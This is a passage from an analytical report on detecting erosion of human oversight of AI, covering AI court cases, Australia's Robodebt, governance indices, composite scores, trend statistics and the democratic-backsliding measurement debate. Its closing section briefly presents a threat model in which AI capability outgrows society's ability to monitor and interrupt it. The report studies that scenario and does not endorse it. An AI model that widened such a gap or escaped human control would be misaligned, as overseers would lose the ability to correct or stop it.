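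Workday argued that *Loper Bright* had invalidated an earlier ruling that let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law, because that ruling rested on an interpretation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. The EEOC had withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Chang argues that the case against Workday can survive all of this because it rests on the words "any agent" and on long-established law about what an agent is. A count of federal enforcement actions could therefore fall to zero while private plaintiffs continued to enforce the law, as long as they could get into court.

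*Trump v. Slaughter* was about who controls the agencies. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute let the president remove commissioners only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)). Chief Justice Roberts's opinion treated the Federal Reserve as different, but did not do the same for agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

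An official who investigates an AI company that the president favours can now lose the job for doing so. The FTC's legal powers have not changed, so a list of those powers would miss this. Supporters of this removal power can fairly say that voters elect the president but not commissioners.

Two days after the ruling, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast). *Slaughter* makes it easier for a president to get such a statement from the agency, but the statement has less force under *Loper Bright* because a court does not have to accept the FTC's reading of the law.

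### State laws in federal court

xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit two weeks later. It was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement (Privacy World's *Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

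Colorado replaced its AI law on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued. No court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional, so the equal protection argument can still be used against other states. A record of final judgments would omit the case, although the suit may have influenced the legislature more than many judgments do.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, and the other because it violated the First Amendment. The second ruling is harder for legislators to get around, since Congress could change the platform law by statute but not the First Amendment.

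### How long it took to stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slowly courts can work even when a government is breaking the law. From July 2016 an automated system, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, compared welfare records with annual income data from the tax office. Where details were missing, it assumed people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so to owe money.

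| Event | Date | Months after automated debts began |
|---|---|---|
| A tribunal member rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | March 2017 | 8 |
| The Federal Court declares a debt invalid in *Amato* | November 2019 | 40 |
| The government agrees to settle a class action | November 2020 | 52 |
| The Federal Court approves the settlement | June 2021 | 59 |
| A royal commission reports | July 2023 | 84 |

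The first adverse ruling came quickly but had little effect. Tribunal decisions of this kind were not published and did not bind other cases, and the government did not appeal. When Madeleine Masterton challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the need for a ruling. Deanna Amato then sued, and the government agreed to court orders that her debt was invalid, a week after announcing that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

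By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission found that officials had received legal advice against the method in 2014, before the scheme began. Evidence from the commission helped the claimants reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Lawful erosion would be harder to stop this way, because a court would have no breach to find. But the 40 months are a useful estimate of how long a warning would take if it came only from the courts. The benefits agency in the earlier example had five years before it lost its last experienced caseworkers, and it needed two years to train replacements. A warning after 40 months would leave 20 months for training, which is four months too few.

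### Coding a ruling

Each entry should record a court's answer to one question, because a single case can answer several. In *Mobley*, for example, the ruling on agents widens accountability, while the ruling on bias tests narrows it. Each entry needs five fields.

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Question decided | Who is liable, what a company must disclose, whether output is speech, how much power a regulator has, or which government may regulate |
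| Direction | Widens accountability, narrows it, is disputed, or leaves the question open |
| Level of court | Trial court, appeal court or highest court |
| Reach | The people, companies and agencies that the answer binds |
| Finality | Provisional, under appeal or final, plus any later settlement or change in the law |

Three of the cases would look like this:

| Field | *Garcia*, May 2025 | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, February 2025 | *Trump v. Slaughter*, June 2026 |
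|---|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Who is liable: can a chatbot app be a product? | What must a company explain about an automated decision? | How much independence does a regulator have from the president? |
| Direction | Widens | Widens | Disputed |
| Level of court | Trial court | Highest EU court | Highest US court |
| Reach | The parties only, though other judges may follow it | Courts in 27 countries | The FTC, and probably many similar agencies |
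| Finality | Provisional, then the case settled | Final, unless lawmakers change the GDPR | Final, unless the Court overrules itself or the Constitution changes |

Conway's remark about speech would get a separate entry, with its direction coded as "leaves the question open". Coders also need to revisit old entries. For example, the finality field for *Garcia* should have changed in January 2026 to record the settlement, although the text of the 2025 order had not changed.

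*Slaughter* is the hardest of the three to code because it could narrow accountability under the current president, who favours light regulation, but a later president could use the same power to make a reluctant agency enforce the law. The entry should state both effects. Counting later dismissals would show which has mattered more.

### Why the cases that reach judgment are unusual

Adding up the directions of these rulings would give a misleading trend, because litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in a 1984 paper, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. In a simple version of their model, *J* is the amount a court would award, *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, *q* is the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial. They go to trial only if

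(*p* − *q*) × *J* > *C*.

If $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $150,000, the case should go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of their own chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's estimate of it. A gap that large is unlikely when the law clearly favours one side, so the disputes that reach judgment are mostly close ones, and plaintiffs tend to win about half of them, whatever the law is. If courts became much more hostile to people harmed by AI, lawyers would stop bringing the weakest claims and settle others for less, and the win rate might hardly change. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that this selection is usually only partial, so win rates still contain some information about the law. That is a reason to publish them with a warning.

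The model also assumes that both sides have the same amount to lose, but an AI company often has more. Suppose the plaintiff estimates an 80 percent chance of winning and the company estimates 40 percent. The plaintiff will accept no less than $650,000 (the expected award of $800,000 minus trial costs), and the company will pay no more than $550,000, so they go to court. If losing would also expose the company to $1 million in similar claims, it will pay up to $950,000, and the case settles. Companies therefore have most reason to settle the cases that could set an expensive precedent. Character Technologies and its co-defendants reached a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", according to one plaintiff's court filing. The settlement left no ruling for other families to rely on, though the families who accepted it may have been right to do so.

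A falling number of suits is just as ambiguous, because AI systems may have become safer or people may have found it harder to bring a case.

### What to measure alongside the rulings

The spread of arbitration clauses is a good early sign that users are losing access to the courts. These clauses send customers' disputes to a private arbitrator, usually without a public judgment, and many also ban group claims. Every January, an analyst could count how many of the 20 most widely used AI services require arbitration in their terms. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. In September 2026 a judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, though he dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). According to Bot Mutiny, xAI lost a similar attempt because the notice on its sign-up page was not conspicuous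 enough. A company can fix that with a clearer notice, so the win for users may not last.

Dismissals for lack of standing show how many people a court turns away without deciding whether a company broke the law. A plaintiff in an American federal court has standing only after suffering a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages for the wrong flag because the agency had not sent their files to anyone. AI may make standing harder to prove because rejected applicants often do not know whether software scored their applications. Workday makes this argument about most of the 15,000 people in the age claim.

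Averaging only the finished cases understates time to judgment, because the fastest cases finish first. Suppose people file 100 suits in January 2024. By January 2027, 40 have ended, after an average of 14 months, and 60 are still pending. The median time for all 100 suits is therefore more than 36 months. The indicator should also count settlements separately from judgments. Otherwise, a year with many settlements would look like a year in which courts worked faster.

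## What existing AI governance indices can and cannot detect

None of the main AI governance indices can yet reliably detect a decline in human oversight. An index that did so would save analysts the slow and expensive work of collecting court rulings, bill clauses and staffing figures for dozens of countries.

### What the indices measure

Stanford University's AI Index collects data each year on subjects from research to public opinion. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts national strategies, laws and legislative hearings. The report also treats human oversight and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) as parts of responsible AI, but Stanford HAI acknowledges that the data to track some parts of responsible AI over time do not exist. Stanford's separate Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries on 42 indicators, from private investment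 to the number of AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

Oxford Insights, a British research organisation, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index every year. The index assesses how well a government can use AI to benefit the public, according to a summary by the bank Credit Libanais. The 2025 edition scores 195 countries out of 100, using 69 indicators in six groups, which include governance, infrastructure and public sector adoption.

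The Global Index on Responsible AI covers in more detail whether governments carry out their policies. Its makers hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence. The second edition came out on 8 July 2026, two years after the first. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of the cases where a country has an active law or policy. Only 18 percent of countries require their governments to disclose the AI systems they use.

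The AI and Democratic Values Index has appeared annually since 2021. Its 2025 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (Center for AI and Digital Policy, 2025), sorts 80 countries into tiers using 12 metrics. The AGILE Index, led by researchers in Beijing, covered 14 countries in its first edition. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) expanded it to 40 countries and 43 indicators.

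The OECD's policy database, which its staff update continually, describes AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations without scoring them. In February 2026, the OECD (2026) also launched a composite index of national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the OECD's AI recommendation.

Two other indices grade companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appears twice a year. Seven experts grade nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators but no fixed weights. The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether developers publish each of 100 kinds of information, such as the computing power they used in training. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

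*Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, is the only one of these projects built to track gradual disempowerment. It gathers related news and measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. These measures would show how much AI does, but not whether people can still check it.

| Index | Practice or documents? | Repeals and delays | Stable method? | Capacity, access and power to stop | Reporting delay |
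|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Mostly documents and events | Mentioned in the text | Partly, with new dimensions in 2026 | Not scored | Yearly, covering the previous year |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Both | Only as a lower score | No, rebuilt in 2025 | Mainly capacity to use AI | Yearly, plus the age of borrowed data |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Both, kept separate | Only as a lower score | No, three dimensions became five | Oversight bodies and government disclosure | Nine months after the evidence ends |
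| AI and Democratic Values Index | Both | Only as a lower score | Probably, with 12 broad metrics | Mainly rights and democratic institutions | Yearly |
| AGILE Index | Both | Only as a lower score | No, expanded and revised in 2025 | Mainly governance tools | Yearly so far |
| OECD policy database | Documents | A status label for each entry | Not applicable | Describes powers without scoring them | Days to months |
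| AI Safety Index | Company practice and pledges | Graders note weakened pledges | Mostly, with 35 of 37 indicators kept | Outside testing and who can halt a release | About a month |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies publish | Shows lost disclosures | No, new indicators in 2025 | Public information only | About a year to prepare |
| Tracking AI Influence | Use of AI | News only | Not applicable | None | Continual |

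### Testing the indices on five known changes

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how the main indices are built, but deliberately leaves out their results. A backtest examines those results by taking changes with known dates and checking whether the scores moved in the right direction.

Of the five changes here, the end of the US reporting duty for frontier developers reduced oversight, and the narrower US definition of high-impact AI probably did too. The start of California's SB 53 and the start of the EU AI Office's enforcement powers increased it. The EU's Digital Omnibus was mainly a delay.

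| Index | Reporting duty ends, January 2025 | Narrower definition, April 2025 | SB 53 starts, January 2026 | Omnibus, July 2026 | EU enforcement, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Mentioned, not scored | Not scored | Counts laws when they pass | No edition yet | No edition yet |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Not comparable | Not comparable | No edition yet | No edition yet | No edition yet |
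| Global Index on Responsible AI | Not comparable | Not comparable | No edition yet | No edition yet | No edition yet |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Unclear, perhaps offset by state laws | Unclear, perhaps offset by state laws | May have helped the US | No edition yet | No edition yet |
| AGILE Index | Not comparable | Not comparable | No edition yet | No edition yet | No edition yet |
| OECD policy database | No scores | No scores | No scores | Missing from the AI Office entry | Powers listed before they began |
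| AI Safety Index | Grades companies only | Grades companies only | Background for graders | No edition yet | No edition yet |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Average fell, but for other reasons | Grades companies only | No edition yet | No edition yet | No edition yet |

No index clearly shows any of the five changes. The Global Index on Responsible AI should have had the best chance of showing the change to the US reporting duty. Its first edition had three dimensions and used evidence from November 2021 to 1 November 2023, according to Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). President Biden signed the order that created the duty two days before that period ended, and President Trump revoked the order during the period that the second edition covers, so comparing the two US scores might have shown a drop. But the second edition has five dimensions, so its US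 score of 53.34 cannot be compared with the earlier one.

The Readiness Index has the same problem. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three groups, according to the Tashkent Times, and the 2025 edition used 69 in six.

The United States ranked in the middle of the 2026 AI and Democratic Values Index. *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have supported that position while the White House pursued deregulation. If so, the single national score hid a federal loss behind state gains. The next edition will help test this explanation, because Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law a month after the article appeared.

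The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, the year the US reporting duty ended, but the fall does not show that the index detected the end of the duty. The duty required companies to report confidentially to the government, whereas the index is based on what they tell the public. A company could have stopped reporting to the government without losing a point.

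The OECD database was the quickest to cover the EU, but its coverage was poor. Its analysts updated the entry *EU AI Office* (2026) on 28 July, the day after the Omnibus took effect, without mentioning that law. The entry described the office's power to fine model developers as if it already applied, though that power began five days after the update. It also gave the office's start year as 2004 instead of 2024.

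An index can also be accurate but too late. The Global Index on Responsible AI stopped collecting evidence in September 2025 and published its results more than nine months later, almost 18 months after the reporting duty ended. If the third edition comes out two years later, the Omnibus will first affect scores in mid-2028. That would be soon enough on the benefits agency's timetable, which allows five years to act, including two for rebuilding. Waiting for another edition to confirm the decline would make the warning a year too late.

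### Credit for plans and for adoption

Several indices give governments credit for plans they have not carried out. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reports that Türkiye ranks second in its region in the 2025 Readiness Index, although Oxford Insights notes that it has not fulfilled some earlier strategy commitments. India's high score partly reflects plans for a governance group that did not yet exist. Nigeria is the top African country in the Global Index on Responsible AI, and Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* reports that the assessment cites commitments in the country's 2025 AI strategy.

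Company grades can have the same fault. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index have no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that they received some credit in that area just for signing voluntary commitments.

A strategy has some value as evidence because it may be the first step towards a working regulator. An index could give it provisional credit that expires after, say, two years unless the government has hired staff or spent money on it.

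One answer to this problem is to measure what officials do. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) notes that strategies do not automatically change practice, so it examines how public servants use AI. But adoption can rise while oversight weakens, as happened at the invented benefits agency.

The Readiness Index combines adoption and governance in one score, so gains in one can hide losses in the other. If all 69 indicators counted equally, a country that fell from 100 to zero on one of them would lose about 1.4 points overall. A rise of ten points on each of ten adoption indicators would offset that loss. The real weights differ, but any average across so many subjects will change little when a single power is lost.

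### Grades that miss a retreat

The AI Safety Index shows that graders can notice a retreat from safety pledges even when the overall grade does not reflect it. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

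Anthropic nevertheless kept the C+ it had received the previous winter, and Meta's grade rose. The overall score is the average of six areas, so dropping a whole letter grade in one area lowers a company's overall score by only 0.17, less than the 0.3 between a C+ and a C.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the published report lists the grade as a C in its results table but a C+ in the text. The numerical scores for each area are better for tracking trends.

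### Scores that move when the method changes

An index's scores can also fall partly because its method changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average is about 49, which reduces the fall from 17 points to 9. This comparison is still rough because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

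Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can point out or publish information that researchers would otherwise miss. Similarly, scores rose in 2024 because the researchers had begun asking companies for reports and many disclosed new information in response.

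Some of the decline was still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing the same company's disclosures on the same item from year to year avoids most of the problems with the average. Wan and colleagues could publish a list of every disclosure that a company stopped making.

Rankings are even harder to interpret, because a country's rank also depends on how other countries score. Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that the country had risen to 49th place. But Oxford Insights had replaced its framework and increased the number of countries from 188 to 195 since the previous edition, so the higher rank does not prove that the Philippines improved.

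Agreement between indices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the indices share sources and experts. According to *Data Critique*, the 2024 Readiness Index took much of its data from other indices, so an old or mistaken figure could affect several rankings. Yi Zeng, who leads the AGILE Index, also grades companies for the AI Safety Index.

### What the makers say their indices are for

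Most of these indices were not designed to detect erosion. Oxford Insights aims to help policymakers bring AI into public services, so it makes sense for its scores to rise with adoption. The Future of Life Institute hopes that public grades will pressure companies to improve, and for that purpose a prompt, readable grade may matter more than a perfectly consistent series. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes AGILE as more valuable for exposing gaps, such as strong strategy documents with weak enforcement, than for ranking countries.

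Other index makers do promise to show change over time. The Center for AI and Digital Policy says its index can be used to assess progress and identify trends. AI4D, the programme that funds the Global Index on Responsible AI, says on its page about the index that one aim of the second edition is to track gaps over time. Wan and colleagues argue that an index gets its value from repeated editions. These three can fairly be criticised when a new method makes their editions hard to compare, although each had reasons to update its method. A list of indicators written in 2023, for example, would miss much of what AI agents do now.

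### The smallest changes that would help

The Global Index on Responsible AI would be the easiest to adapt, because it already separates rules from their implementation and has an expert in every country. It could keep its full survey and add a fixed core of ten questions about oversight. Seven could come from subjects it already covers, such as whether a government must disclose its own AI systems. The other three would cover how many technical posts at the AI regulator are filled, what the government can require frontier developers to show it, and who can order a system to stop. Questions about powers and staff should stay relevant longer than questions about particular technologies.

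The experts would update these ten answers every quarter, log each repeal, delay or expiry with its date, and record state laws separately from national ones. For 135 countries, this would take 5,400 answers a year, compared with more than 68,000 data points for the second edition.

The core answers should stay out of the main score. If the makers had to reword a question, the experts would answer both versions for a year. Each country has only one expert, and a new expert may judge the same facts differently, so the outgoing and incoming experts should both answer the core questions at each handover.

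With these changes, the figures for the first quarter of 2025 would have shown the end of the US reporting duty. The next quarter's figures would have shown the narrower definition of high-impact AI as a possible loss of disclosure, and those for early 2026 would have shown SB 53 as a gain under state law. The entries for EU countries in the third quarter of 2026 would have shown the AI Office's new powers and, separately, the delay to the high-risk rules, with both the old and new start dates.

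## Combining the indicators and detecting a trend

A government that answered ten questions about oversight every quarter would soon have many figures, and ministers and journalists would ask for a single score. A single score is easy to report, but whoever compiles it has to decide how far strength in one part of oversight makes up for weakness in another.

### What a single score assumes

Suppose an analyst scores an agency from 0 to 1 on each of the five parts of oversight. The agency gets 0.8 each for legal authority, information, skilled people and a real say in decisions, but only 0.1 for the power to stop or replace the system. Three common rules for combining these scores give very different overall results.

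| Rule | Total | What can make up for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.66 | A gain of 0.1 in one part makes up for a loss of 0.1 in any other |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.53 | Doubling one part makes up for halving another |
| Minimum | 0.1 | Nothing makes up for the weakest part |

If the agency's score for power to stop the system had fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, it could restore its arithmetic mean by raising the other four scores to 0.975. To restore its geometric mean, it would have to raise them to about 1.35, which the scale does not allow. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second agency that scores 0.6 on every part also scores 0.6 under all three rules, so it ranks below the first agency on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

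The minimum is closest to how oversight works, because good information about a dangerous system is of limited use if nobody can stop it. But it reflects only the weakest part. If the agency's other four scores fell from 0.8 to 0.2, its overall score would stay at 0.1. Measurement error also tends to push the minimum too low. If all five parts were truly at 0.6 and each reading had a random error of about 0.1, the lowest reading would average 0.48.

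Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures democracy largely through expert surveys, compromises by averaging an additive score and a multiplicative one to produce its electoral democracy index. A simple version of this rule would give the agency 0.35. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain V-Dem's rule in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, and repeat the standard advice to multiply where an attribute is necessary and to average only where one attribute can stand in for another.

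A dashboard avoids the choice by showing each figure separately. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of Life Assessment Is Too Important to Be Left to Economists* quotes a 2009 commission on economic measurement, which pointed out that a meter adding a car's speed to its remaining fuel would not help the driver. The OECD says a dashboard also has to be small enough to understand.

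Combining figures can reduce the risk of false signals, which is why statisticians merge business surveys, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). This works when several noisy series measure roughly the same thing. An analyst could therefore average vacancies, length of service and test results into one figure for skilled staff, but should not average that figure with a measure of the power to stop a system.

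### How long a slow decline stays hidden

Random variation can hide a steady decline for years. Let *b* be the fall in a measure between one observation and the next, *s* the standard deviation of the noise, and *n* the number of evenly spaced observations. If the noise in each observation is independent of the rest, the average estimated slope, divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error in that estimate), is

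*z* = (*b* ÷ *s*) × √(*n*(*n*² − 1) ÷ 12).

Analysts often treat a slope as real once *z* reaches 2. If a measure falls by 5 points a year and the noise is 10 points, five yearly observations give a *z* of 1.6 and six give 2.1. The sixth arrives five years after the first, when the measure has already fallen 25 points.

Quarterly figures with the same noise fall by only 1.25 points per quarter, so detecting the trend takes 15 observations over three and a half years. Even with that many, the chance of detection is only about 50 percent, because the estimated slope will be below its average about half the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes eight yearly observations or 19 quarterly ones.

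The hypothetical benefits agency needs a warning within three years to train replacements in time, and neither series provides one that early. If the noise were 2 points instead of 10, as it might be for a count of filled posts, six quarterly observations would be enough to detect the trend, and the warning would come after 15 months.

Noise is often correlated, because an unusual quarter tends to follow another unusual quarter. A backlog or a large batch of odd cases can affect several readings in a row, so each new reading adds less information. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is *r*, and it fades steadily with distance, the standard error in a long series grows by a factor of about

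√((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)).

For a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.7. The effect is somewhat smaller in a short series, but the quarterly example would still need 20 observations, or nearly five years of data, instead of 15. With 20 readings, an analyst who ignored the correlation would also have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a decline where none exists, instead of 2 percent.

None of this applies when a power is repealed or a law expires. Those events have dates, so an analyst can record them the same day without waiting for a trend.

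### False alarms and missed declines

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. If the agency investigates whenever *z* reaches 1, the quarterly series needs only ten observations, or two and a quarter years. That leaves time to train replacements. But a stable measure will show a decline this large about 16 percent of the time.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on what the alarm triggers. Let *p* be the chance that a decline is real, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of checking. Checking makes sense if

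*p* × *M* > *F*.

Even a weak signal justifies redeciding a few hundred closed cases, because that is a small burden compared with losing a workforce that nobody can rebuild. A public claim that oversight is eroding needs stronger evidence, because people would learn to ignore such claims after repeated false ones. An analyst could therefore start an investigation at *z* = 1 and announce a decline at *z* = 2.

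Watching more indicators makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent measures are all stable, the chance that at least one shows a decline of two standard errors is about 21 percent. Requiring at least two to decline together cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2 percent, but this rule would miss the loss of a single essential part of oversight.

### The dispute over democratic backsliding

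Political scientists have argued over whether counts or expert ratings better detect slow institutional decline. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng noted that average scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, had fallen modestly over the previous decade. They looked instead at facts that need little judgement. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered.

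Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Experts who read more news about backsliding might have become harsher in their ratings, or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in counts. They argued that expert bias probably explains at least part of the gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections, and they are not.

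Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that recent backsliding tends to leave elections in place while weakening the press, the courts and civil society. They also tested whether growing pessimism among experts had biased the scores. If it had, scores should have fallen almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and those who had become more pessimistic should have lowered them. On any one variable, however, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed an old rating, with no systematic move towards pessimism.

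The V-Dem researchers found serious faults in the counts, too. Little and Meng had averaged 12 of them into a summary index. Turkey scored highest on it in 1980, the year its army seized power. China received a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because it had formal term limits and most of the data that would have lowered its score were missing.

Little and Meng had warned against using the index to score individual countries. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to critics, they added that nobody had disputed the flat election figures or directly tested whether all experts' standards had changed in the same way.

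*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts. About half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, which should have revealed any effect of global pessimism. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The same question did make experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants. The result is evidence against a large bias but does not rule out a small one, because the plausible effect ranges from −0.11 to +0.02 and one survey question is a weak substitute for years of bad news.

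A compromise method found a smaller decline. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues trained a statistical model on data from before 2000 to predict expert scores from 26 observable facts. When they applied it to later years, the predicted V-Dem average began to fall in 2018, whereas the actual average began to fall in 2013.

#### What this means for measuring oversight

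An index made only of counts would probably miss the most important erosion of AI oversight, because the numbers of signatures, statutes and filled posts can stay constant while reviewers stop reading the files. Election results have the same weakness as a measure of democracy. Experts on AI read a lot of alarming news, so their ratings of an agency may be harsher in 2030 than in 2026 even if its oversight has not changed.

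It therefore makes sense to publish counts and ratings side by side and to ask experts narrow questions. An expert's mood is less likely to affect the answer to "Can this regulator order a model off the market?" than the answer to "Is oversight getting worse?" New experts should also rate some earlier years, as V-Dem has asked its new experts to do since 2020. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes a third source, records of individual events, which show in detail how erosion happens but are hard to add up across countries. For AI, these records would be a dated log of repeals and expiries of oversight rules.

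Researchers who study oversight can also test it directly, which those who study democracy cannot do by planting a test case in a national election. If the counts are steady and the ratings fall, oversight researchers can run a seeded-error test to see whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

### Series breaks and missing reports

Part of the apparent decline in democracy may come from a change in how it was measured. Weitzel and colleagues' model predicts Freedom House's scores well until 2005, but then its predictions keep rising while the actual scores fall. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23.

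A break in the series also restarts the wait for a detectable trend. If detecting a trend takes six yearly observations and the government redefines the measure every five years, a decline may never show up. The narrower American definition of high-impact AI meant the federal inventory had to start a new series in 2025.

If an agency measures both the old and new versions of an indicator for a year, an analyst can join the two series. If the old version reads 60 and the new one 48 that year, multiplying later readings by 60 ÷ 48, or 1.25, puts them on the old scale, so a new reading of 44 becomes 55. This assumes that the ratio between the versions stays the same, which becomes less likely as AI systems change.

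Refusing all changes would be a mistake, though. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025) draws on the history of thermometers, in which scientists began with an imperfect measure and used the results to improve it. Measures of AI oversight are at an early stage and will need similar corrections. Keeping only a core set of questions fixed allows the others to be revised.

Missing reports can distort a trend even if the definition stays the same. Suppose eight agencies score 75 and two weak ones score 40, for an average of 68. If the weak agencies stop reporting, the average rises to 75, although nothing has improved. Knutsen and colleagues found a similar problem in the democracy data, where countries with missing figures were more likely to be backsliding. According to the OECD handbook, no statistical test can establish whether figures are missing because they would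 have been poor. It is safest to compare only the agencies that report in both years and to list the others by name.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once authorities try to use it for control. For example, if a regulator has filled 70 of its 100 posts and its minister promises a staffing rate of 90 percent, the regulator can abolish 25 vacant posts and report 93 percent without hiring anyone.

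Knutsen and colleagues describe how a test for election fraud might become less and less useful. Officials who invent results tend to favour certain digits, so researchers look for unusual patterns in the published numbers. Once the method is public, officials can randomise the digits to avoid detection. A low reading may then mean either that the elections were honest or that officials have become better at hiding fraud.

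Targets can also improve oversight. The OECD argues that what governments measure strongly influences what they do, and hiring 20 inspectors adds oversight staff even if the regulator does it to improve its figures. Targets become a problem when it is easier to change the figure than to change the oversight it is meant to measure.

The best defence against gaming is to pair each published indicator with a check that is harder to influence. For staffing, the indicator might be the number of filled technical posts, and the check might be a test of whether staff find errors planted in safety reports. If the number of filled posts rises for three years but the test results don't improve, the regulator may be hiring people for appearances. Managers can game the check too once they know when it will come or what is in it.

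### Oversight compared with AI capability

A measure of oversight can stay constant while people lose control, because the systems they oversee become more capable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as a gap,

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control),

where the terms stand for what AI systems can do and for society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. It concedes that neither has an agreed measure, so the gap is a way of thinking rather than a number anyone can calculate. A trend test on control alone would find no slope however long the analyst waited.

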